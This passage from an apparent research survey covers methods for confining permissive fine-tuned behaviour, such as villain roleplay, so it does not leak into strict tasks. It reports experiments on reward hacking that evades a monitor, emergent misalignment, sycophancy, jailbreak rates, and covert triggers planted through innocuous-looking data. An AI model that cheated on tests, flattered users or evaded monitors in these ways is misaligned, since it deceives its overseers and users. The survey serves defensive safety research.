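| Sandbox | 38 | 27 |
| Simulation | 43 | 33 |
| Quarantine | 51 | 37 |

The word "quarantine" removed the entire benefit for risky advice and most of it for broader misalignment. The same wording had no effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice, so the model had learned to connect the bad behaviour with the idea of a special mode and not just with the token. This is probably hard to avoid, because the documents had to explain the token in ordinary words to give it a meaning.

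An ordinary inoculation prompt contained the risky advice better than the extra documents did, and contained the broader misalignment about equally well. The document method was also difficult to tune. It did little in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in one with 550 billion. In the 120-billion-parameter model, 1.8 billion tokens of documents worked less well than 300 million.

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) had better results with a token that marks dangerous biological knowledge. They inserted the token before hazardous sentences in a collection of scientific text and continued training the model on that text. They then fine-tuned the model to refuse hazardous questions without the token, but to answer the same questions when the token came directly before the reply.

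On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, this method reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B from 79.2% to 17.9%, while its accuracy on harmless subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. When Lee and colleagues left out the hazardous answers and taught only the refusals, hazardous accuracy fell to 1.9%, but harmless accuracy fell to 47.9%. When the models had to write out their answers, the one trained with marking refused 87.9% of hazardous questions and 30.1% of harmless questions about viruses, while the one trained only on refusals refused 94.7% and 48.2%. Marking therefore made the model slightly less safe but avoided many unnecessary refusals.

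Adding the token to a question didn't unlock the hazardous answers, and the refusal rate rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. The token may have failed because fine-tuning placed it immediately before the reply, where users of a hosted model can't write. This protection depends on the company controlling how the system turns text into tokens. Anyone with a copy of the weights could put the token anywhere.

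The training data may explain much of the difference between the two results. Lee and colleagues trained the model on each hazardous question both with the token, which permitted an answer, and without it, when the model had to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues attached the token to all the risky advice, and their fine-tuning on that advice included no safe answers to the same questions. A developer who uses a reserved token should therefore pair permissive examples with strict ones wherever possible.

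### Finding the triggers and removing them

Text similarity does not reliably predict which prompts will act like the marker. "You write secure code" shares little with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", yet it can trigger the same behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) instead recorded the model's activations just before it began to reply and measured how close they were to its average activations on the marked training examples.

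They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of harmful advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt as the inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. The researchers then ranked other prompts by how strongly they brought the behaviour back. This ranking correlated with how similar the model's internal states under each prompt were to those under the inoculation prompt. The rank correlation was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one, where 1 means perfect agreement. Similarity between the prompts' texts had lower correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

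The difference was greater when the suppressed behaviour was writing in capitals. Internal similarity was at least 0.90 in both models, while text similarity was slightly negative. These are only correlations in two versions of one model family and don't show that the internal state causes the behaviour. They are still useful because a developer can compute the similarity for thousands of real strict prompts and examine the closest ones first.

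Developers can also train a model so that the inoculation prompt no longer triggers harmful behaviour. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) started with models that had learned harmful behaviour under an inoculation prompt. They collected each model's answers without the prompt, then trained it to give the same answers when the prompt was present. In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, misalignment under the prompt fell to nearly zero. It also fell when they reworded the prompt or hinted at it.

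Each test used eight questions with five answers each. Even if all 40 answers in a test were harmless, the true rate of misalignment could still be about 7%, so only the average over several models and datasets is convincing. Consistency training in this form also removes the behaviour the marker was meant to permit. That is ideal for insecure code, but it would stop a model from playing villains when it is supposed to. A developer could instead apply the training only to prompts that resemble the marker, but not to the marker itself. The experiment did not test whether a model can learn such a fine distinction.

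A milder measure is to add "self-report" examples, in which the model describes itself, to the marked data. In an experiment with GPT-4.1, *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that this reduced the spread of misalignment from the inoculation prompt to related prompts.

### Clean data can strengthen the marker

In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that harmless data can strengthen the effect of harmful data, which developers normally expect it to weaken. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of reward hacking, all with an inoculation prompt that told the model to care only about passing the grading script. With this prompt present, the trained model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. The researchers then replaced 80% of the examples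 with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under a normal assistant prompt. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, although only 194 examples of reward hacking remained.

The rate stayed low, at 4.5%, with the normal assistant prompt. With a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't mention reward hacking, it was 9.5%, compared with 5.0% in the untrained model. The honest answers therefore made the model more sensitive to the marker and to at least one similar prompt.

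Clean data has the strongest effect when it closely resembles the marked data but lacks both the marker and the behaviour. Replacing the honest answers with general instructions gave a rate of 9.7% under the inoculation prompt, while replacing them with maths problems gave 6.0%, no more than reward hacking alone.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every marked example contains both the task and the marker, so it is unclear from the marked data which one goes with the behaviour. Training tends to make small changes, so the model learns to link the behaviour to the task, which is the larger part of the prompt. When the model later gets an ordinary question with the marker, the behaviour doesn't appear because the task is missing. Adding clean examples of the same task rules out the task as the explanation, and the model then links the behaviour to the marker.

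Let n be the number of marked examples, m the number of clean ones, and q their similarity to the marked ones, from 0 to 1. The share of the behaviour that appears on an ordinary question with the marker is then

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm)).

The constant a measures how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task, and c measures the same for the marker. If a = 50 and c = 1,500 (illustrative values), training on 5,000 marked examples and no clean data gives L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76, but adding 100,000 unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

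An experiment with the same numbers of examples showed a similar jump. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German. The lists contained no German words, so someone reading them would have found nothing suspicious.

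This may also be why a nonsense token failed in Tan and colleagues' experiment with insecure code. Every training example contained the token, so the model had no unmarked code for comparison.

For a permissive task, the effect is partly welcome, because the developer wants the behaviour to depend on the marker and not on the task. But the behaviour that increased in the reward-hacking experiment was general misalignment, which nobody had permitted. A developer also cannot approve a permissive dataset by testing a model trained only on that dataset, because the reward-hacking examples would have looked almost harmless in such a test and then become more harmful in the final mixture.

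### Choosing and applying a marker

Wichers and colleagues offer a way to choose an inoculation prompt. The developer gives each candidate to the model before training and picks the one that most strongly produces the behaviour. In four of five cases, the strength of this effect correlated at 0.57 to 0.90 with how well the prompt worked in training. The method failed on a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, because none of the candidates affected it.

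Several wordings are worth trying. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery in the maths experiment, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. A specific description may also leak less than a general one. When Dubiński and colleagues replaced the prompt about unexpected characters with one that asked for the answers of a well-known 20th-century person, no model claimed to be Hitler without that prompt or a very similar one. This is weak evidence because it compares only two prompts.

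Developers also have to decide which examples to mark. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied datasets in which most examples combine a useful trait with an unwanted one, such as good use of technical terms in harmful financial advice. Marking every example can make the useful trait depend on the marker too, so they left the marker off a set of clean examples, 5% of the data. They gave these examples a variety of ordinary prompts, including some that explicitly rule out the unwanted behaviour, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training.

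In all six experiments, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the method led to less leakage of the unwanted behaviour into unmarked prompts than marking everything did. On average, the models also kept more of the useful behaviour. Repetition accounted for part of the gain, but the method still did better than marking everything with the same repetition. Varied prompts also helped. In an experiment that taught a model to state its confidence without also writing in verse, giving the clean examples a single standard prompt led to more leakage than marking everything. Varied prompts led to less leakage than the single prompt.

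If a developer leaves the marker off an example that contains the unwanted behaviour, leakage rises substantially. Marking a clean example by mistake has little effect on leakage, so developers should mark any example they are unsure about.

Marking clean examples on purpose can even be useful. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of the answers to marked prompts with clean ones, the unwanted behaviour under the marker fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced. Such examples teach the model that the marker often changes nothing. Clarke and colleagues studied a different kind of dilution, in which the clean examples don't carry the marker and so teach the model that the marker matters.

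A marker is easy to add and requires no change to the training algorithm, but it can interfere with behaviour the developer wants. In GPT-4.1, the instruction to speak Spanish also made the model less likely to learn to write in capitals. A marker can also make a model easier to misuse. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more likely to misbehave when a prompt asked them to, and one of these also complied more often with harmful requests in general. In preliminary experiments, inoculation sometimes became less effective as training went on.

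No prompt can elicit some behaviours, because the model refuses to produce them or hasn't yet learned how. For these cases, Riché, Tan and colleagues replaced the prompt with an adapter (*Inoculation Adapters*, 2026). They first trained the adapter to produce only the unwanted behaviour, then froze it and attached it while a separate adapter learned the task. Afterwards, they removed the first adapter and kept the second. This prevented a model from learning hate speech that no prompt could elicit from it beforehand, and it created far fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompts did. The simplest version strongly suppressed the unwanted behaviour but kept less of the wanted behaviour than a prompt did. The results of nine experiments were too uncertain to show how much better the adapters were overall.

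If the marker has to stay in use, as it would in a fiction product, the developer must also keep it from users who should not have it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues added a password to the inoculation prompt and trained the model to answer without the unwanted behaviour when the password was wrong. Even the most effective wrong or altered password then brought back much less of that behaviour than the correct one. A company could itself add the password to conversations that belong to the permissive task and delete it from anything users type.

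## Confining permissive behaviour to separate parameters

When developers mark permissive examples with a prompt, the model still uses the same weights for every task, so a prompt that resembles the marker can trigger the permitted behaviour. Developers can instead keep that behaviour in separate weights and switch them off when the strict rules apply.

In the simplest arrangement, a developer finishes training the strict model, freezes it and trains only an adapter on the permissive task. With the adapter off, the model is identical to one never trained on the permissive task, so leakage is zero whatever the adapter has learned. Other methods share more between the tasks and can't guarantee this.

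| Method | What the tasks still share | What selects the active part |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | At most the starting weights | The company's software |
| One adapter per task on a frozen base | The base, which the permissive task cannot change | The company's software |
| Removable modules trained together with a shared core | The core, which permissive data may change | The company's software |
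| Routed experts | The router, many experts and often other layers | A learned router, for each piece of text |
| Updates limited to some layers or directions | All the weights | Nothing, since every weight is always active |

Researchers were giving tasks their own weights before today's language models existed. Progressive networks (2016) add new weights for each task and freeze the earlier ones. PackNet (2018) prunes the network after each task to free weights for the next. Both were meant to stop a network from forgetting old tasks as it learned new ones. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes PackNet as alternating between pruning and gradient routing, a more general technique in which the developer chooses which weights each training example can change.

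Confining permissive behaviour to separate parameters depends on how reliably the system chooses when to use them. If a user has opened a company's fiction product, its software can turn on the permissive villain adapter without reading the prompt. If a classifier instead infers the task from the prompt, a user can disguise a forbidden request as fiction. Suppose the classifier sends 2% of forbidden requests to the permissive weights, which answer half of them. The model then answers 1% of all forbidden requests, even if its strict weights never answer any.

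Separate weights also don't stop the model from complying with requests that are forbidden in every task. A user of the fiction product may ask for a working bomb recipe while the villain adapter is on. The model fine-tuned to play Freddy Krueger failed to refuse most harmful requests, and training that role into an adapter instead would not change that. The permissive training data therefore still needs examples in which the character stays menacing but withholds the recipe.

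### Removable modules in pretraining

A base model learns from text that contains villains, poisons and computer attacks, and an adapter added later can't isolate what the base model already knows. Some researchers therefore separate the material during pretraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) introduced Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reserves a small share of a model's weights for one kind of knowledge. SGTM treats training examples in three ways.

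1. If an example has a label saying that it belongs to the reserved topic, the whole model processes it, but only the reserved weights change.
2. If an example clearly belongs elsewhere, SGTM sets the reserved weights to zero while the model processes it, so that the other weights learn to work alone.
3. If the label is uncertain, all the weights are active and all of them change.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The third rule matters because no one can label a huge collection of text perfectly, and the uncertain part will contain some of the reserved topic.

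Shilov and colleagues tested confinement to separate parameters by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, had no label. After removal, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The researchers call this ratio leakage, but it measures leftover knowledge rather than forbidden behaviour. The ratio fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

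The proposed explanation, called absorption, is that once the reserved weights have specialised in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too. Measurements of gradient size support this for the reserved weights, which received much larger updates from Spanish than from English. The other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size alone doesn't explain why those weights learned so little Spanish.

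In a more realistic test, the researchers removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each of the model's blocks for biology. At any given level of general knowledge, the model knew less biology than models trained without the biology articles, probably because those models could still learn some biology from articles on medicine and chemistry. The method slowed general learning by 5–6%. Relearning biology to the level of an ordinary model took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU, a method that removes knowledge after training.

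In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended this to several removable modules and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds one small module per topic to every layer. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then compared it with a set of five separate models, each trained without some of the topics, and with a frozen general model that had one adapter per topic. All three methods kept and removed topics about equally well, but the separate models took five times as much compute to train.

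The methods gave different results when half the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues score each topic by the share of ordinary training that would give the same performance, so a removed topic should score low. Removed topics scored 0.60 with GRAM, and 0.85 with either separate models or adapters. The latter two methods treated unlabelled text as general, so the base model learned the restricted topics from it. A developer who relies on adapters therefore has to know that the base model hasn't already learned the restricted topics.

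The model also did worse at virology with all four adapters on than with the virology adapter alone, while GRAM's modules worked as well together as alone. This difference would matter to a company that permits both villain characters and security lessons in one product.

GRAM's separation is incomplete by design. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, half of the training batches on restricted topics also updated the shared core. More sharing helps the model learn the topic but isolates it less, so a developer mainly concerned with the strict task would choose less sharing. Roland and colleagues note that overlapping abilities may be impossible to separate by any method, and that they don't know whether later instruction training would preserve the separation.

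Behaviour may be harder to isolate than knowledge. A model that never learned virology cannot explain how to grow a virus. But a villain's threats use ordinary words and an ordinary understanding of people, which the model needs for every task. Removing a module for playing villains would therefore remove the model's tendency to threaten but not its ability to do so.

### GRAFT: routing bad behaviour into a removable adapter

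*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) presents GRAFT, a method that applies gradient routing to behaviour. GRAFT is designed for cases where a monitor detects only some of the reward hacking.

In one toy task, penalising the answers that a monitor flags fails to stop the unwanted behaviour. The model earns 1 point for naming the colour of a banana and another 0.1 for each use of a word such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flags "actually" but misses "indeed", so if the developer penalises flagged answers, the model learns to write "indeed" every time. GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which weights to update on each answer.

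1. Add two adapters of equal size to a frozen model, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter.
2. Let the model attempt the task with both adapters on, and have the monitor check each attempt.
3. Update both adapters on unflagged attempts, but only the forget adapter on flagged ones.
4. Also train the retain adapter alone in an "anchor" environment, ideally one where cheating is impossible.
5. After training, remove the forget adapter.

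Leaving out scaling factors, the gradients for the two adapters are

g_retain = Σ_unflagged g + Σ_anchor g

g_forget = Σ_unflagged g + 2 Σ_flagged g.

The factor of 2 compensates for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without this factor, the model would learn detected cheating more slowly than undetected cheating, and the monitor would again act like a penalty. The Adam optimiser's rescaling of gradients would largely cancel such factors, as it does gradient projections, so Ward and colleagues base the rescaling on the gradients before routing.

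They also adjust GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, by leaving flagged attempts out of the average reward for a prompt. Otherwise, successful cheating would raise that average, so honest attempts would fall below it and the retain adapter would learn mainly from low scores.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and the number game in which Khalifa and colleagues studied cheating. The model could cheat by replacing the test, changing the problem, or deleting the rule that it must use each number once. The monitor caught every replaced test and nothing else. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of problems.

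With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the rule on about 26% of problems. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that this model never cheated. When the researchers trained both adapters on every attempt and then removed one, the model still cheated on about 22% of problems. With routing, it cheated on 1.6% after the removal, although it had replaced the test on up to 38% with both adapters on.

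The GRAFT model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the base model in a version of the game where cheating was impossible. The two-adapter model trained without routing improved just as much, so routing explains the lower cheating rate but not the better arithmetic. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the resulting model solved fewer problems than the GRAFT model. The GRAFT figures come from eight training runs, while those for most other methods come from three.

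Cheating learned in the game also spread to other programming tasks, but only while the forget adapter was on. On LeetCode problems in a similar format, the base model cheated 11.5% of the time. The trained model cheated 39.6% of the time with both adapters on and 9.9% with the forget adapter removed. The model trained with a reward penalty cheated about 39% of the time. In four of five prompt formats less like the game's, cheating hardly rose above the base model's rate even with both adapters on. Removing the forget adapter in those formats lowered performance by 3 to 7 points.

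### When routing is worth the trouble

GRAFT's advantage over inoculation prompting depended on the training problems. In another version of the game, half of the prompts stated that only the arithmetic counted, and on those prompts the reward ignored any changes to the test. Inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both cheating and solve rates in this version. Every method reached about the same solve rate, because the model could keep learning arithmetic from that half of the prompts.

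Joint training on a permissive and a strict task resembles this second version, since training never rewards the permissive behaviour on the strict prompts. A developer could therefore reasonably try a marker first, since it is much simpler to add than routing, and turn to routing if the behaviour returns in tests with similar prompts.

Ward and colleagues also tested GRAFT with supervised fine-tuning, training Qwen3-32B on records of programming work. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When the prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model did so on none of 99 test tasks. The untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%, and a two-adapter model trained without routing cheated on about 80%. Without that instruction, almost all the models cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the model trained without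 routing solved more tasks than the GRAFT model. Each result comes from one training run, and finding no cheating in 99 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

The researchers suggest three reasons why GRAFT also suppresses cheating that the monitor misses. A model that already earns the reward through detected cheating is less likely to discover other kinds. The forget adapter may also make undetected cheating likely enough that the retain adapter has little left to learn from it, which is how inoculation prompts are thought to work. Or the forget adapter may absorb updates from undetected cheating, as the reserved weights in SGTM seem to absorb unlabelled Spanish. The first reason can't explain the supervised results, where the model doesn't generate its own training examples, and the evidence for the other two is weak.

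GRAFT can fail if the model starts cheating on every attempt, because the retain adapter then has no honest attempts to learn from. This happened in one version of a sorting task. Useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. In two of six toy tasks, leaving out the anchor training reduced performance to nearly zero. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose simple rule-based monitors and tasks in which reward penalties fail, so their results don't show how often GRAFT would beat a penalty in practice.

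A company with a fiction product would keep the forget adapter and switch it on for that product. The company usually knows which examples come from the permissive task, so it could train an ordinary adapter on them without a monitor. Routing is useful when permissive examples are scattered through general data and no one can find them all. No experiment has yet tested whether an adapter trained this way works well as a permissive mode.

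The inoculation adapters of Riché and colleagues stay fixed while the model learns its task, unlike GRAFT's forget adapter. In one experiment, they trained a model only on French text in a cipher it couldn't yet write. With an inoculation adapter for the cipher attached during training, the model learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher. An inoculation prompt didn't prevent the model from learning the cipher. Versions that learn when to weaken the adapter preserved more of the wanted behaviour but created more unexpected triggers.

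### Do routed experts isolate tasks?

Many large language models already use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small, separate networks called experts. An expert that receives no tokens from a task gets no gradient from it. If villain dialogue and medical advice used entirely different experts, training on one would leave the other's experts unchanged.

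Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) tested this assumption in *PRISM*, using adapters that work as experts. They trained three vision-language models on six tasks in turn. Each layer had four experts, and the router picked one for each input. Routing looked well separated, since the router sent between 54% and 99.5% of each task's inputs to the expert it used most for that task, compared with 25% if it had used all four equally.

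The gradient results were less reassuring. For each pair of tasks, the researchers compared the two gradients in the pair's most active expert. Across three models with 15 pairs each, 43 of the 45 cosine similarities were zero or negative, and the lowest was −0.34. Some tasks had to share a most active expert, because there were six tasks and only four experts.

This count may overstate the conflict, because cosines close to zero predict almost no interference. The measured forgetting is better evidence of harm. Performance on earlier tasks fell by 7.1% on average after training on later ones. It still fell by 6.8% when the researchers froze the router after the first task, so changes in routing were not the main cause. Wu and colleagues explain that a router can shrink a conflicting gradient but cannot reverse its direction.

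The experiment measured forgetting in question answering and didn't count forbidden replies. A model with hundreds of experts would also have more room to separate tasks than one with four. The experiment still shows that a developer can't infer isolation from a plot of which experts each task uses.

Experiments with languages support the same conclusion. In *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that widely used languages and rarer ones use largely different experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, though they share more experts in the middle layers. On a scale from 0 (no shared experts) to 1 (identical sets), the overlap between Bengali and English was 0.12 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle and 0.05 in the late ones.

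Zheng and colleagues then froze the router and trained only 128 experts chosen for one language. Training on Indonesian raised the question-answering score in Indonesian from 26.9 to 31.8, but it also raised the Bengali score from 51.5 to 54.0. Training experts chosen for Bengali on Bengali raised the Bengali score only slightly more, to 54.2. The model may have learned something general about the format of the answers. This spread is useful when it improves another language, but permissiveness could spread in the same way.

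Researchers still disagree about how far the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites growing evidence that experts specialise by function or meaning, but also cites work arguing that these models spread knowledge even more widely than ordinary models do.

The router itself can make a model less safe. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) found that after fine-tuning on either harmful or harmless data, harmful requests were less likely to reach the experts important for safety. A model could therefore refuse less often even if those experts stayed the same. The proposed remedy penalises changes in how the router handles harmful requests during fine-tuning. Freezing the router would prevent such changes, but Wu and colleagues' experiment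 shows that tasks can still interfere inside the experts.

### Training only the late layers

A developer can also keep a single set of weights and restrict which layers training on the permissive task can change. Every weight stays active on strict tasks, so some of the permissive behaviour may still spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much this restriction helps.

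They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then counted unsafe answers on that topic and on others, such as cooking and do-it-yourself. They varied the learning rate, the length of training, the amount of data and other settings. For each pair of topics, the results fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in).

Here p_in is the share of unsafe answers on the training topic and p_out is the share on the other topic. The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The slope β measures how quickly unsafe answers on the other topic increase as the model learns the behaviour on the training topic.

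Changing an ordinary training setting mostly moved a model along the line. In Qwen2.5-14B, neither weight decay, which discourages large weights, nor using LoRA adapters instead of training all the weights changed the slope by more than 0.13. These settings therefore reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the behaviour, which is little help to a developer who wants the full behaviour on the permissive task. An adapter's rank can also affect how strongly a model learns the behaviour, which may help explain why training on insecure code caused different amounts of misalignment at different ranks.

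Restricting training to three consecutive layers changed the slope. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training late layers gave a lower slope than training early ones in all ten pairs of topics and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers typically lowered the slope by 0.28 compared with training every layer.

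A lower slope helps only if the model has learned the behaviour well. Suppose both lines have an illustrative intercept α of −0.5. If 90% of medical answers are unsafe, a slope of 0.63 gives 62% unsafe answers on do-it-yourself questions, and late-layer training, with a slope of 0.37, still gives 49%. If 50% are unsafe, both give 31%. If 10% are, late-layer training does worse, giving 16% rather than 10%. Real intercepts differ between methods, so a developer needs to compare the predicted rates, not just the slopes.

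The line also doesn't fit every model equally well. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted one model's results from those of the other four, the median R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.67 for unsafe advice. For the sports and medicine pair, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A developer could instead fit a line to several short training runs of their own model to estimate how far the behaviour would spread after a longer run.

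Sycophancy, by contrast, spread to other topics whichever layers the researchers trained. Models trained to flatter users who asked legal or medical questions flattered users about as often on other topics, with a slope close to 1. The researchers suggest that sycophancy generalises so easily that models respond to new topics as they do to the training topic. Late-layer training is therefore unlikely to confine flattery to one product.

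It is not known why late layers limit the spread of unsafe advice. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the activations had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope did not change steadily with depth. The training data contained no strict examples, and no real product would permit the unsafe advice. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with villain dialogue and strict examples to find out whether late-layer training reduces leakage from villain dialogue into strict tasks.

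### Keeping updates away from safety directions

A finer restriction lets all the layers change, but only in directions that shouldn't affect refusals. GuardSpace, from *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), does this using the inputs that harmful prompts produce inside the model.

For each layer with weights W, it collects the inputs x that the layer receives from a set of harmful prompts. It then splits W into a part that matters for those inputs, which it freezes, and a part that barely matters, which becomes the starting point for an adapter BA. Finally, it finds a projection P that turns every collected x into zero, and places P in front of the adapter. If W′ is the frozen part, the layer's output for a collected input is

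(W′ + BAP)x = W′x,

whatever the adapter learns. This resembles removing the conflicting part of a gradient, but it works on the layer's inputs.

Suppose all the collected inputs have the form (h, 0). The projection removes the first number, so the adapter receives (0, 0). If a new harmful prompt produces (3, 1), the adapter still receives (0, 1) and may change the reply. If a villain scene produces (3, 0.5), the adapter receives only (0, 0.5) and may have trouble learning the scene. The projection therefore protects only partly against unfamiliar harmful prompts, and it may make permissive behaviour harder to learn when permissive prompts resemble forbidden ones.

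The reported tests avoid this second difficulty, because the models learned school maths and text classification. After Llama-2-7B-Chat learned the maths, its average harmful score was 3.6% with GuardSpace and 14.4% with the best earlier method. Its maths accuracy was also slightly higher with GuardSpace, at 28% against 26%. Wu and colleagues' measurements suggest that other tasks could be harder to separate. The directions occupied by different tasks' inputs overlapped by 0.70–0.74, compared with 0.15–0.19 for the directions of the tasks' gradients.

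Developers can instead put the strict behaviour in the adapter. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the percentage of new jailbreaks that succeeded in one test, then the percentage score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Original | All weights, refusals only | All weights, refusals and general data | LoRA adapter, refusals only |
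|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 / 70.4 | 0.1 / 67.2 | 16.3 / 68.8 | 7.8 / 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 / 54.5 | 0.1 / 9.3 | 15.3 / 63.4 | 0.5 / 53.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7 / 56.8 | 0.0 / 6.3 | 29.4 / 55.5 | 7.2 / 53.4 |

Training all the weights on refusals alone stopped nearly every jailbreak but badly damaged two of the models, which often refused harmless requests. The adapter gave most of the protection and lowered knowledge scores by at most 3.4 points. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the adapter's changes being largely at right angles to the main directions of the original weights. A developer could switch such an adapter on for strict tasks and off for permissive ones, though the researchers didn't test this. If the adapter failed to switch on, the model would fall back on its weaker original refusals, so a permissive adapter that is off by default is safer.

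In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety has directions of its own in five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the weight changes produced by safety training, kept the strongest directions, and limited later fine-tuning to them. Maths training improved maths more in these directions than in random ones, but harmful training also made the models more harmful. The directions strongly affected behaviour in general, not only safety, so a safety adapter that avoids the model's existing directions doesn't prove that safety has its own.

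They then trained models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the update along the supposed safety directions. This reduced both harmfulness and maths ability. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as much, with less damage to maths. Harmful and helpful prompts also produced overlapping activations, which is a problem for methods like GuardSpace that rely on telling them apart. GuardSpace's good results may therefore depend on the downstream task being very different from the harmful prompts.

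Directions for misalignment are no easier to block. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes to selected internal features during fine-tuning. After two passes through a dataset of harmful financial advice, one model still gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time despite a strong penalty. The directions may also depend on the data. Earlier work had found similar misalignment directions after training on different datasets (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found a different direction for each domain in its datasets. A developer who blocked the direction found with one dataset could therefore miss the direction learned from another.

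## Testing a trained model for leakage

Unless the permissive behaviour is in a separate adapter or model, an engineer has to test the finished model for leakage. The test requires training at least two more models for comparison, because violations by the jointly trained model don't by themselves show that the permissive task caused them.

### The comparison models

Training a model only on the strict task tests whether the training method can teach the strict rules at all. If this model breaks those rules as often as a model trained on both tasks, removing the permissive task will not help.

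The other comparison model trains on the strict task and on neutral data, which replaces the permissive data in equal amount. If N is the neutral data, the difference between the joint model and the strict-only model splits into two parts:

C(A(S, P)) − C(A(S)) = [C(A(S, P)) − C(A(S, N))] + [C(A(S, N)) − C(A(S))].

The first bracket measures the effect of the permissive behaviour itself. The second measures the effect of adding other data, which includes ordinary forgetting. Suppose the strict-only model answers 0.5% of forbidden requests, the neutral-data model 2% and the joint model 3.5%. Half of the 3-point rise also occurs with neutral data, so that half is not due to the villains.

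Fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model considerably more harmful. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) fine-tuned three models on Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions, and their harmfulness rose to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. *CANARY* (2026) found no such effect from a harmless change of persona or from random text, while the same share of harmful medical advice led to harmful replies on up to 27% of prompts. But that test used only 30 prompts, so a model that gives harmful replies 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of giving none.

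The neutral data should resemble the permissive data in everything except the permitted behaviour. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code, and counted only the difference between them as emergent misalignment. For villain dialogue, a good match would be scenes of the same length and format with kind characters.

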